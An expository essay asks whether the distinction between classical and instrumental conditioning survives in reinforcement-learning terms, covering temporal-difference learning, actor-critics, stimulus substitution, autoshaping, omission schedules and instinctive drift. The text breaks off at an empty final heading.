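# Classical and Instrumental Conditioning in Reinforcement Learners: Does the Distinction Survive?

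## The two kinds of conditioning in the terms of reinforcement learning

Classical and instrumental conditioning are the two standard laboratory procedures for studying how animals learn about rewards and dangers. In classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, an outcome such as food or a shock follows a signal, whatever the animal does. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour, such as when a rat gets food only if it presses a lever. Psychologists have long argued over whether these procedures engage two kinds of learning or one.

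Reinforcement learning gave that argument a new form. The field studies how an agent, animal or machine, can learn to behave from rewards and punishments alone. Many of its algorithms learn from prediction errors, the differences between the reward an agent expected and the reward it got. An agent can use the same error to learn both what a signal predicts and which act to choose. So perhaps the old distinction concerns only how experimenters set up their apparatus, or perhaps animals have something that the algorithms leave out.

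### A dog and a rat

The classical experiment comes from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. A surgeon first moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek or chin, so that an experimenter in a separate compartment could measure the saliva drop by drop. On several occasions a metronome sounded and food followed at once. Pavlov (1927) reported in *Conditioned Reflexes* that when the metronome then sounded alone, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and eleven drops came in 45 seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where the food usually appeared and licked its lips. Food put straight into the mouth produced saliva within 1 to 2 seconds, with no training.

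Food is the unconditioned stimulus, the outcome that needs no learning to have an effect. The metronome is the conditioned stimulus, the signal whose meaning the dog learns, and the dog's salivation to the metronome is the conditioned response. Even the sight of food is a learned signal. Pavlov describes puppies, raised by a colleague on milk alone, that did not salivate at the sight of bread or meat until they had eaten some on several occasions.

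The bell from popular accounts of Pavlov's work appears in his lectures, in a test of timing. One dog heard a loud electric bell 5 to 10 seconds after it got food, and 374 pairings produced no conditioned response. A buzzer that started before the food produced one after a single pairing. The reversed order failed with all five dogs tested. This is evidence against the idea that a signal and an outcome need only occur close together, since a bell that comes after the food is just as close to it but doesn't signal that food is coming.

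In the instrumental experiment, an experimenter puts a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever. Each press delivers a food pellet, and the rat presses more and more often. B. F. Skinner, who devised the apparatus, also worked with pigeons that pecked at a key. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist) reports that a single delivery of food right after a peck is enough to raise the rate of pecking while the bird stays hungry. If pecks stop producing food, the rate falls back to its original level or below it.

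The rat's experiment becomes classical, like the dog's, if we disconnect the lever from the dispenser and have a timer drop the pellets after a tone, even though the rat, the lever and the food stay the same.

### Values and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning describes both experiments with the same few terms. A state is everything about the agent's situation that bears on the problem, such as a ringing bell or a position in a maze. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a reward is a number representing how good or bad the immediate result is. A policy is a rule that links states to actions, often with probabilities. Collins (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a person who goes to a favourite restaurant 90% of the time and tries others the rest of the time.

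The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The E denotes an average over chance outcomes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. γ can be read as the probability of surviving each time step, as in the textbook chapter *Learning to predict*. A reward three steps away is then worth less because the animal may die before receiving it.

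An endless sum looks impossible to learn, since the agent would have to wait for ever to find out whether its estimate was right. What rescues the idea is that values at neighbouring moments have to agree. If the estimates are correct, the value now equals, on average, the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. The temporal-difference error measures how far a single step departs from that agreement:

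δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

After each step, the agent adds a fraction of the error δ, set by the learning rate, to V(now). A positive error means the state was better than its stored value, so the value goes up.

In a simple example, a trial has a signal, then a delay, then a reward of 1, after which the trial ends and no more reward can follow. The learning rate is 0.5 and all values start at 0. There is no discounting (γ = 1), which causes no problem because the trial ends.

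| Trial | Error on the step from signal to delay | Signal's new value | Error on the step from delay to reward | Delay's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial only the delay gains value, because only the delay comes right before the reward. On the second trial the signal leads to a state already worth 0.5, which produces an error even though no reward arrives at that step. Value thus spreads backwards from the reward, one step per trial. With more trials both values approach 1 and both errors approach 0. This is consistent with Pavlov's late bell, whose value stays at 0 if nothing good follows it.

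The theory needs the error to explain experiments in which counting pairings predicts the wrong result. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and the experimenter adds a light, the animal learns little about the light, even though food still follows the two together. *Learning to predict* explains that the tone already predicts the food, so there is no error left to drive learning about the light. In another experiment, two signals are trained separately until each has a value of 1, then presented together with a single reward. The summed prediction is 2 and the reward is 1, so the error is −1, and the response to each signal falls even though the animal has received more rewards.

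The scheme also fails to explain why an animal that has heard a signal many times with no outcome is slower to learn about it later. Under the simple rule, those early presentations should have taught the animal nothing, since it expected no reward and got none. *Learning to predict* addresses this by having the learner track its uncertainty as well as its estimate. The early presentations make the learner more certain about the signal, so it revises its estimate more slowly. Still, evidence from the brain supports the basic error. Collins recounts that in monkeys, and later in other species, recordings showed that the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, resembled a temporal-difference error, though she adds that more recent work finds richer and less uniform signals.

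### From prediction to action

Nothing so far has involved a choice. The most direct way to add one is the actor-critic, an algorithm with two parts. The critic learns state values from δ, as above. The actor stores a tendency to take each action in each state, and the same δ adjusts those tendencies. A positive δ strengthens the tendency to take the action that came just before it, and a negative δ weakens that tendency (Woergoetter and Porr, *Reinforcement learning*).

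This helps with the old problem of how a delayed reward can strengthen an earlier action. Suppose a rat has to press a lever, wait for a light, and then walk to a trough. The food arrives well after the press. But if the light already has value, the prediction error occurs as soon as the light comes on, in time to strengthen the press.

Psychologists knew this effect as conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal of reward can itself reward an action. If a light has come before food in the past, rats will learn to press a lever that only switches on the light. Suppose the light has a value of 0.8 and the chamber a value of 0. The first press gives δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 (again with γ = 1), and the actor's tendency to press goes up. When the light then goes off with no food, δ = 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the light loses value. So the light can keep rewarding presses only if food sometimes follows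 it.

Second-order conditioning is the purely classical counterpart. In another lecture, reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, Pavlov reports that a new stimulus that accompanied the metronome, without food, also came to produce the food response. In both cases V(next) takes the place of a reward, and the equation is the same whether it updates the value of a stimulus or the strength of an action. This is probably the most natural mathematical reason to suspect a single learning process.

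Other algorithms give each action its own value. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. Q-learning updates it with an error much like δ, using the Q-value of the best action available in the next state as that state's value. SARSA, a close relative, uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next.

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better the action is than the average for that state. Suppose pressing is worth 1, grooming is worth 0, and the rat does each half the time. The state is then worth 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for pressing and −0.5 for grooming. If the critic's values are right, the average δ after an action equals that action's advantage, so an actor that learns from δ ends up favouring the better actions.

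Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, point out that the value of a state does not favour either action under a common rule for choosing between two. The rule makes the probability of each action depend on the difference between their advantages. Both advantages contain the same −V(s), so it cancels, and only the difference in Q-values counts. If that difference is the same, the agent will choose in the same way whether the situation promises a large reward or a small one.

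All the methods so far are model-free. The agent chooses using stored values or action tendencies learned from past experience, without looking ahead to outcomes. In model-based control, the agent has a model of what each action leads to and what reward is available there, and it uses this model to calculate the value of an action when it needs to choose. This takes more computation than using stored values, but a new fact can change the choice at once, while stored values adjust slowly when the environment changes.

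### A convenient fiction

Reinforcement learning includes a prediction problem, in which the agent learns how much reward to expect under the policy it already follows, and a control problem, in which it looks for the policy that brings the most reward. Many authors equate classical conditioning with prediction and instrumental conditioning with control. Woergoetter and Porr class classical conditioning as a prediction-only problem because the animal's response does not influence the experiment. *Learning to predict* likewise uses classical conditioning as its example of pure prediction and covers control in a separate chapter.

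The assumption let modellers study value learning without worrying about choice, which led to accounts of signals in combination and of second-order conditioning. But Dayan and colleagues call it "convenient, though fictive", because nobody observes a prediction directly. Pavlov counted drops of saliva, and we know that the dog predicted anything only from responses like this.

A modeller who treats classical conditioning as prediction therefore has to add a rule that turns values into behaviour, because the theory of prediction does not include one. Woergoetter and Porr note that a critic cannot generate actions on its own. An animal with a critic and no actor would learn what the metronome predicts but would not act on that prediction.

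The responses are also too specific to come from a single number. A tone before a shock makes a rat freeze, while a light before food draws the animal towards it. When a lit key comes before food, pigeons approach the key and peck it, although the food arrives whether they peck or not. Dayan and colleagues point out that pigeons start pecking reliably in less time this way than when they are fed only for pecking. Standard reinforcement learning does not explain why expecting food should make a pigeon peck in particular, still less why the pecking can persist in omission experiments, where it prevents the food from arriving.

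How much damage does this do? The theory of how values are learned survives it. The dog may well learn about the metronome by something like δ. What fails is the further claim that value learning is all there is to classical conditioning. Woergoetter and Porr's argument is sound as a description of the apparatus, which delivers the food regardless, but the dog is not thereby a passive forecaster. (Even the apparatus can mislead. A rabbit that closes its eyelid just before a puff of air gets the puff anyway, and yet the blink has surely changed what the puff feels like.)

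Instrumental conditioning can't be equated with control alone, because it also involves prediction. A rat that presses a lever for food also learns to associate the lever and the chamber with food, and an actor-critic needs its critic's predictions to learn control. Dayan and colleagues write that virtually all conditioning situations involve both classical and instrumental circumstances.

### Four distinctions under one name

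Much of the confusion comes from using "classical" and "instrumental" for at least four different contrasts. An experiment that settles a question about one contrast can leave the others unresolved.

The plainest difference between the two kinds of conditioning is in the procedure. The outcome depends on what the learner does in instrumental conditioning but not in classical conditioning. The experimenter can check this in the program that runs the apparatus, without any theory of the learner. Nobody disputes that the distinction exists in this sense.

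The procedure does not determine what the learner learns. *The Basic Findings In Instrumental/Operant Conditioning*, a university course chapter, lists three candidates: a link from stimulus to response, from response to outcome, or from stimulus to outcome. Edward Thorndike, who timed cats as they learned to escape from puzzle boxes, held that a satisfying outcome strengthens the link between the situation and the successful response but is not part of that link. On his view, a cat can learn to pull the rope without expecting the door to open. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding candidates are, in the same order, a policy, a set of Q-values or a model for actions, and state values for signals. A rat trained to press a lever has the opportunity to learn all of these.

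The two kinds of conditioning also differ in how the learner selects its response. An instrumental learner can, in principle, attach any act it can perform to any situation, and it learns from the consequences which act to choose. A Pavlovian system, in the sense that Dayan and colleagues use, attaches a built-in response such as approach or withdrawal to whatever predicts an outcome. An older version of this contrast set reflexes against voluntary behaviour, but that distinction is hard to maintain because either system can make an animal walk towards something. Dayan and colleagues give the two systems the same goals. If a light predicts food, the instrumental system learns to press the lever that turns the light on, while the Pavlovian system makes the animal approach the light once it is lit. Omission experiments are relevant to this contrast because they put the built-in response in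 conflict with the rewarded one.

The remaining contrast is between model-free control, in which the learner stores the value that guides it, and model-based control, in which it computes that value by looking ahead. Psychologists usually connect this contrast with the one between habits and goal-directed actions, which they test by making the outcome unwanted after training. Collins warns that the two contrasts match less closely than they seem to, and that the model-free/model-based distinction may not reflect how the underlying mental processes are divided. In any case, it cuts across the other contrasts. Dayan and colleagues count both habits and goal-directed actions as instrumental and separate the Pavlovian system from both. A signal's value, like an action's, might also be either stored or computed when needed. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may then have more in common with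 a dog that salivates because of a stored value than with a rat that presses because it expects a pellet and wants one.

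## Stimulus substitution: how a signal comes to produce the response

A state value is a number, and it does not specify a response such as a dog's salivation or a pigeon's pecking. Pavlov explained the conditioned response without values. On his theory, which psychologists call stimulus substitution, the signal comes to act in place of the outcome and so triggers whatever response the outcome already triggers, without the animal gaining any new responses. *The Basic Findings In Classical Conditioning*, a university course chapter, describes an animal as born with reflexes that a few natural stimuli can set off, and conditioning as adding to those stimuli.

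Pavlov thought that pairing connects the brain centre excited by the metronome to the one excited by food, so the metronome triggers salivation through the food centre. The American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that the signal becomes connected directly to the movements of the response. *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning*, from the same course, points out that both versions predict a strong resemblance between the response to the signal and the response to the outcome. They disagree on whether the animal must respond in order to learn. Light and Gantt conditioned temporarily paralysed dogs, which learned without making the response. This result is consistent with Pavlov's version but hard to reconcile with Hull's.

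### Eating one light and drinking another

Salivation is a coarse test of the theory because there are few ways to salivate, so a pigeon's peck is more informative. Psychologists call the procedure with the lit key and the free food autoshaping. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the first 70 pigeons trained this way pecked the key within 160 trials.

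A pigeon opens its beak wide to take grain but barely opens it to drink. In *The form of the auto-shaped response with food or water reinforcers*, Jenkins and Moore (1973) examined how pigeons pecked a key that signalled grain or water. They filmed the birds at high speed, recorded the force of each contact and had judges rate the movements. Hungry birds struck the grain key as if they were pecking grain, and thirsty birds made drinking-like movements at the water key.

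To test whether hunger alone makes a pigeon peck at a signal as though it were food, Jenkins and Moore deprived birds of both food and water. The form of the response still depended on which of the two the signal predicted. They then gave such birds two signals in random order, one for food and one for water. Most of the birds "ate" the food signal and "drank" the water signal. Each bird's needs were the same on both kinds of trial, so the difference must have come from what each signal predicted.

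Rats behave similarly towards a lever that slides into the chamber just before the outcome. Peterson and colleagues, whose work Lewon and Domjan describe, found that rats licked and gnawed a lever that came before food, but mostly sniffed and pawed one that came before rewarding brain stimulation.

### Where the copy fails

Even in the pigeon, the match is close but not exact. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* carries the abstract of an experiment on how pigeons open their beaks, in which the conditioned gape was similar but not identical to the gape at real food or water. A defender of substitution could attribute this to the physical differences between a plastic disc and a grain of wheat.

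Larger mismatches appear when the experimenter changes the signal and keeps the outcome the same. In *Conditioned stimulus as a determinant of the form of the Pavlovian conditioned response*, Peter Holland (1977) paired either a tone or a light with food. Rats startled and jerked their heads at the tone, but reared and turned towards the food tray at the light. If both signals stood in for the same food, they should have produced the same behaviour. Part of the difference may be the rats' original reactions to a noise or a flash, which training made stronger. But the type of signal also affects where the animal goes. Cleland and Davey, again in Lewon and Domjan's account, found that rats approached a light that signalled food, but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicker.

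William Timberlake and Douglas Grant (1975), in *Auto-shaping in rats to the presentation of another rat predicting food*, used a live rat as the signal. The rats approached the other animal, sniffed it and made social contact, although a rat that treated the signal as food should have tried to bite it. Timberlake (1994), in *Behavior Systems, Associationism, and Pavlovian Conditioning*, contrasts the traditional emphasis on how the outcome strengthens associations with an account that starts from behaviour organised before training. In that account, food engages a repertoire of food-related behaviour, and the kind of signal helps determine which part appears.

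In some experiments the conditioned response is the opposite of the response to the outcome. Morphine dulls pain, yet cues that regularly come before the drug can make a rat more sensitive to pain. Stimulus substitution can still explain this if the true unconditioned response is the body's reaction against the drug's effect, rather than the effect itself. The cue then does produce a copy of the unconditioned response. But this defence lets the theorist decide afterwards which of two opposite effects counts as the response.

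In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* (1978), Woodruff and Starr designed a cleaner test, in which the outcome never produced the movements in question. They force-fed chicks by hand in the dark, so the birds had no chance to approach or peck at the food and water used in training. In the test, a coloured key lit up for 6 seconds, then the experimenter lifted the chick out of the box and put mash, water or sand into its beak. The chick swallowed and fidgeted slightly.

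After 11 to 21 pairings with food, the chicks began to strike the key with quick pecks. Chicks in the water group began to respond after 43 to 53 pairings. They stretched slowly towards the key and scooped or nibbled at it, as chicks do when they drink. Over the whole experiment, 137 of the 140 contacts with the food signal were pecks, and 142 of the 147 contacts with the water signal were drinking movements. No chick approached the signal for sand.

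There were only four chicks in each group. The observer who classified the movements also delivered the outcomes and so knew which movement to expect, although a second observer on closed-circuit television agreed almost completely. If the result is right, the signal can't have taken over a response to food in the beak, because food in the beak produced no pecking. In Woodruff and Starr's alternative, "learned release", the feel of food in the mouth marks the food as important and readies an inborn sequence of approach and pecking, which the signal then triggers. On this account, the lit key acts like the sight of grain, even for a chick that has never fed by sight.

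### What the signal calls up

The strict theory, on which the two responses must be the same, is therefore false, and Lewon and Domjan report that psychologists no longer regard conditioning as primarily substitution. But the outcome does affect the response, since the chicks pecked when the outcome was food and drank when it was water. A weaker theory can allow for this by holding that the signal calls up a representation of the outcome, without specifying what the animal then does.

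Some of the best evidence comes from rats' facial reactions to taste. Delamater (2011), in *At the Interface of Learning and Cognition*, describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave rats plain water while playing a sound that had previously come before either sugar solution or bitter quinine. The rats made the mouth and tongue movements they normally make to whichever taste the sound had preceded. Kerfoot and colleagues first paired a tone with sugar, then paired the sugar, without the tone, with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When these rats later drank plain water during the tone, they showed fewer signs of enjoyment and more signs of disgust than the other groups. Because the tone had never been paired with illness, a direct link from tone to licking would have been unaffected, as would a stored value for the tone. The result can be explained if the tone activated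 a representation of sugar, provided that the illness had changed what sugar was worth to the rat.

Early in training, a rat that hears a tone previously paired with sugar may mistake water for sugar. Holland, Lasseter and Agarwal gave rats either 16 or 112 pairings of tone and sugar before making the sugar unpleasant. The tone changed how the rats licked water after 16 pairings, but much less after 112. In both groups, the rats went to the food magazine less often during the tone if the sugar had been made unpleasant. Delamater suggests, in an analysis he calls highly speculative, that the tone at first evokes an "image" that the rat can't tell from the real thing, and later an "expectancy" that keeps some of the sensory detail without the confusion. If he is right, something like literal substitution does happen, but it fades with training.

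The weaker theory survives these experiments but predicts less. Pavlov's version predicts the response to the signal from what the animal does with the food. A representation of food predicts no particular movement until we add what the species does about food and what it can do with a light, a click or another rat. The weaker theory therefore describes what the animal learns but needs a separate account of performance, as state values do.

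### A neuron that learns to substitute

In 1981 the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned the idea into a learning rule that a single model neuron can follow. Wörgötter and Porr (2005), in *Temporal Sequence Learning, Prediction, and Control*, set it out in detail. (They are also the authors of the encyclopedia article on reinforcement learning, which spells the first name Woergoetter.)

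The neuron has two inputs. Food, x₀, arrives through a connection of fixed strength 1, so it always makes the neuron respond, like an inborn reflex. The signal, x₁, arrives through a connection of strength w₁, which starts at 0 and can change. The output is the sum:

v = x₀ + w₁x₁

If w₁ grows, the signal will drive the same output as food, which is substitution in its plainest form. But the signal may be over before the food arrives. The connection therefore keeps an eligibility trace, e, a fading record that the signal was recently there:

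e(t+1) = αe(t) + x₁(t)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. At each moment the connection changes in proportion to the trace and to the latest change in the output, with a learning rate η:

w₁(t+1) = w₁(t) + η[v(t) − v(t−1)]e(t)

A Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when its input and the neuron's output are active together. The rule here is differential Hebbian because it uses the change in the output instead of the output itself.

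Suppose the signal is present only at step 1 and food only at step 3, and α and η are both 0.5. The first trial goes as follows.

| Step | Signal | Food | Trace | Output | Change in output | Change in w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |

The start of the food strengthens the connection. The end of the food weakens it by less, because the trace has faded in the meantime, so the connection's weight is 0.125 at the end of the trial. On the next trial the signal produces a small output of its own, and when that output stops at step 2, the drop reduces the weight by 0.0625, leaving a net gain of only 0.0625. The weight rises to 0.1875, then 0.219, and levels off at 0.25, where the loss at the end of the signal cancels the gain from the food. If the food stops coming,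 only the loss remains, and in this example the weight halves on every trial. Conditioned responses also fade when the signal comes repeatedly without the outcome, which psychologists call extinction.

The rule gives the wrong result when the signal and the food coincide exactly. The trace is then highest just as the food ends, so the first trial changes the weight by −0.5, and the signal comes to suppress the response. Sutton and Barto acknowledged this problem in a 1990 review. Wörgötter and Porr note that experiments with very short or reversed intervals mostly find weak conditioning in the ordinary direction.

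Temporal-difference learning, when a neuron carries it out, uses the same trace but puts the prediction error where the change in output was:

w₁(t+1) = w₁(t) + η[r(t+1) + γv(t+1) − v(t)]e(t)

The reward r is now a separate term, and v contains only the prediction. In the older rule, food is one more input to the neuron, and nothing marks it as good. That rule settles at 0.25, a value that depends on how fast the trace fades, whereas v in the newer rule approaches the discounted future reward. The separate term also allows the brain to generate the reward signal internally, without tying it directly to one of the senses. The two rules are still closely related. Wörgötter and Porr show that in a simple circuit the food input can replace the reward term if the food input's connection starts with a strength of 1.

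### When behaviour changes the input

Wörgötter and Porr's isotropic sequence order (ISO) learning rule comes closer to pure correlation. It treats every input alike, including food. Each input passes through a filter that turns a brief pulse into a decaying wave. Every connection can change, at a rate proportional to its filtered input times the rate of change of the output.

Under this rule, an input cannot change its own weight. If only one input is active, with filtered signal u and weight w, the output is wu. The change in the weight over the whole episode is then proportional to the integral of u times the rate of change of wu. For slow learning, this comes to w times the difference in ½u² between the end of the episode and its start. Since u is 0 at both times, the weight does not change. Learning therefore needs two inputs in sequence, and it stops when either becomes inactive.

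Wörgötter and Porr base most of their argument on a distinction from engineering. A loop is closed if the learner's actions affect what it senses next, as when a press brings the food, and open if they don't, as when food follows the metronome regardless. They hold that reward-based and correlation-based learning are "very similar if not identical" in the open loop and clearly different in the closed loop.

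The equations support the first half of the claim, up to a point. Temporal-difference learning multiplies the trace by the reward plus the change in prediction, and ISO learning multiplies it by the change in all the inputs combined, including food. Both make an early signal take on the effect of a later event. But they differ in extinction, even in the open loop. Once food stops, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning turns negative and the signal loses its value. Under ISO learning, the signal keeps its strength indefinitely because no second input is left to change it. The ISO rule therefore fails to model extinction in Pavlov's dogs, which stopped salivating to the signal when food no longer followed it.

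In the closed loop, an actor-critic uses the prediction error to evaluate its latest action, and Wörgötter and Porr call this evaluative feedback. Their own controller does not use such feedback. It starts with a reflex that responds to a disturbance, and it also receives a signal that tends to come before the disturbance. Learning shifts the reflex earlier, until the response to the early signal prevents the disturbance altogether. The controller keeps an unwanted input at zero rather than maximising reward.

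### The robot that stops bumping into things

They tested this on a robot in an arena with three boxes. The robot had touch sensors, which made it back away from anything it hit, and range finders, which detected an obstacle before contact. At the start, only the touch sensors could affect the motors. Each forward collision gave the learning rule a range-finder signal followed by a touch signal. The robot never needed more than 12 forward collisions to learn to turn away in time. After that, the touch sensors were no longer triggered and the weights stopped changing.

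Here the failure to extinguish is an advantage. A robot with the 1981 rule would avoid the boxes and, with no more touches, gradually lose the connection that made it avoid them. It would then start hitting them again. Wörgötter and Porr also claim that their robot learns as fast as the best reinforcement-learning algorithms, but they base this on another researcher's work and personal communication with him rather than on a direct comparison in the same arena.

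The robot is limited evidence for a difference in principle, because it shows that a learner can master a closed-loop task without a reward term but not that it can do so without evaluation. Someone decided that touch should make the robot retreat rather than advance, and Wörgötter and Porr concede that evaluation is built into the direction of the reflex. An actor-critic has its evaluation built in as well. Wörgötter and Porr's encyclopedia article credits A. Harry Klopf, an early theorist of reinforcement learning, with the observation that the environment never evaluates anything. It delivers sugar or a blow, and the animal has to judge whether that is good or bad. In the actor-critic, the evaluation is a number that can strengthen or weaken any action, while in the robot it is the direction of a single movement.

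That difference is substantial, but it doesn't match the distinction between open and closed loops, or between classical and instrumental procedures. The robot's task is instrumental in procedure, because whether the robot gets hit depends on what it does. But its learning is Pavlovian, because it acquires only an earlier trigger for a response it already had. In an open loop, the outcome arrives whatever the learner does, so evaluating actions can't change it. Only a closed loop, where actions affect the outcome, can show which learner is able to use an evaluation of its actions.

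Successful behaviour may not reveal the difference between the two kinds of learner either. Wörgötter and Porr report that the same controller can learn to fetch food, in what looks like reward seeking. The difference is clearer when the inborn response is the wrong one. Suppose an engineer wires the touch sensors backwards, so that contact drives the robot forwards. The correlation rule would still link the range finders to the reflex, and the robot would learn to charge at boxes from a distance. An actor-critic that was penalised for each collision and sometimes tried turning away could learn to stop charging.

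## Conditioned responses that persist when they cost reward

An experimenter can build an apparatus in which an animal's inborn response keeps the reward away. An animal that learned only from the results of its acts should soon stop responding. Pigeons, pigs, raccoons and chicks have all been in such arrangements, some by design and some by accident, and many kept responding and got less food than they could have had.

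### Pecks that cancel the food

Autoshaping began as a way to save labour. Trainers used to teach pigeons to peck a key by rewarding each movement towards the key. In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, Brown and Jenkins (1968) tested whether the birds would learn without this help. They paired the lit key with free grain 80 times for each bird in each of two sessions. Lewon and Domjan report that most birds first pecked the key between trials 20 and 40.

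Brown and Jenkins looked at how soon each bird started pecking, because accidental reinforcement could explain later pecks but not the first. If a bird happened to peck just before the grain arrived, the grain would strengthen the peck even though the apparatus didn't require it. Birds that got the grain before the light, or got light and grain at unrelated times, did not reliably start pecking.

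Accidental reward could still explain why the birds kept responding. An omission schedule rules this out by withholding the food whenever the animal makes the conditioned response. Sheffield devised the schedule for dogs that salivated to a signal. Lewon and Domjan recount that one of them, Vicki, kept salivating over 800 trials on this schedule.

In 1969 Williams and Williams applied the rule to pigeons. They lit the key for 6 seconds and then gave the bird grain, but a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Ten birds worked under this rule from their first trial, so grain never followed a peck at the lit key. All ten started pecking anyway, and nine kept pecking, though the amount varied considerably between birds. Other birds had first learned to peck for food. After switching to this rule, they pecked slightly less but continued for more than 1,000 trials. Psychologists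 call this result negative automaintenance.

Woodruff and Starr used an omission schedule too, so their force-fed chicks lost the food or water whenever they pecked or "drank" the signal.

A pigeon can keep pecking at a light even when pecking cancels the food, because food still follows the light whenever the bird holds back. Each of these trials repeats the kind of pairing that first produced the pecking, and so restores the light's value. If the pigeon pecked on every trial, food would never follow the light, and the light would lose its value.

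### Animals that would not let go

Keller and Marian Breland wanted to find out whether laboratory conditioning methods would work outside the laboratory. They ran a business that trained animals for exhibitions and television commercials, and by their own count had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the failures they encountered.

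One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but had trouble letting go, and rubbed the coin against the inside of the box before releasing it. When the Brelands required two coins per reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, although it earned nothing, and the Brelands gave up the exhibit.

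Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, they began to repeatedly drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins some 6 feet, and did not earn enough to eat. This happened with pig after pig.

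The Brelands at first suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough. They made it hungrier, and the rooting got stronger. Greater hunger should make a pig that works for food work faster. But if the coin has become a signal for food, greater hunger could also strengthen whatever pigs do to food, such as rooting.

Some of the chickens were trained under conditions closer to an omission schedule. Each had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide to get food, but at least 20% of them grabbed capsules, dragged them into the cage and pounded them on the floor, which brought no food. Some birds did this with more than half of their capsules. Most had pecked correctly while the capsules lay still and started grabbing only when the capsules came rolling towards them.

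Breland and Breland named the pattern "instinctive drift". With continued training, learned behaviour gives way to what the species does with its natural food. Pigs root, raccoons rub and rinse their prey, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. The evidence is trainers' reports, without control groups, and the Brelands selected the examples from a larger number of failures. They allow that accidental reward might explain one case, a chicken that scratched at a platform when it only had to stand there. That explanation is much harder to apply to the pigs, which had a faster way to get the food and had already used it for weeks.

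### Running away from food to reach it

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a food cup they already knew. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so each step towards it left it one step further away. A chick that started 7.6 cm from the cup could reach it by walking 7.6 cm the other way, because the cup would catch up. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it but had to cover twice the usual distance.

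Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. Hershberger also varied whether the cup moved alone or the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it.

| What moved | Success when it moved half as far as the chick | Success when it moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| All the visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched the machinery off at the end, the chicks that had failed reached the cup on at least 97% of trials, so they were neither weak nor short of appetite.

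The ten chicks that had to walk away from a cup that moved alone behaved somewhat like the Brelands' pigs. All ten improved at first and then got worse. They had learned to walk to a piece of glittering tape on the wall, which marked the point where they met the cup, and then turn round and eat. Later they began to turn too early, which sent the cup away from them, and they chased it back and forth.

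One chick in the hardest condition did find a solution. It faced the side wall, stepped sideways until the tape was in front of it, and only then lowered its head to eat. It failed on 6 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup away as the others did.

Dayan and colleagues list this experiment among the failures that suggest Pavlovian interference. Hershberger explains the result by feedback control rather than conditioning. He holds that a chick selects what to approach, and a feedback loop then controls its legs to make the chosen object loom larger. Reversing the effect of each step makes the loop increase errors instead of correcting them. Both explanations imply that reward has little power to reverse the direction of approach, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them. It is also only indirect evidence about conditioned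 signals, because the chicks were running toward a cup of real food.

### What a reward maximiser would do

An ordinary reinforcement learner has no trouble with any of these tasks. On the pigeon's schedule, a Q-learner gets a reward of 0 when it pecks and 1 when it withholds the peck, so its Q-values for the two actions approach 0 and 1 and it learns to withhold. It might still peck now and then to explore, but no more often than it would try any other unrewarded action. The algorithm treats pecking like any other action, so swapping the labels of the two actions would change nothing.

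The pig's task differs only in that dawdling delays the food instead of cancelling it. With a discount factor of 0.999 per second, a reward of 1 is worth 0.94 if it arrives after one minute and 0.55 if it arrives after ten. For the chick, walking away from the cup is another available action, and a learner that tried it would find that it leads to reward.

Failure to try the better action does not explain why the pigs and the chicks with the tape got worse. The pigs had carried coins efficiently for weeks, and the chicks had reached the cup many times before their performance declined. Slow learning does not explain the decline either, because a slow learner in an unchanging task should improve gradually. Failure to try the better action may, however, explain the results of the five chicks in the hardest condition that never got past the nearest starting point and averaged about one success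 a day, since a learner that has never walked away from food has no way of knowing that this works.

The failure is therefore evidence against a model in which the learner chooses only by the learned values of its actions. It doesn't yet prove that there are two learning processes. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) claim to explain instinctive drift, autoshaping and the persistence of autoshaping with a single account.

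### When omission training works

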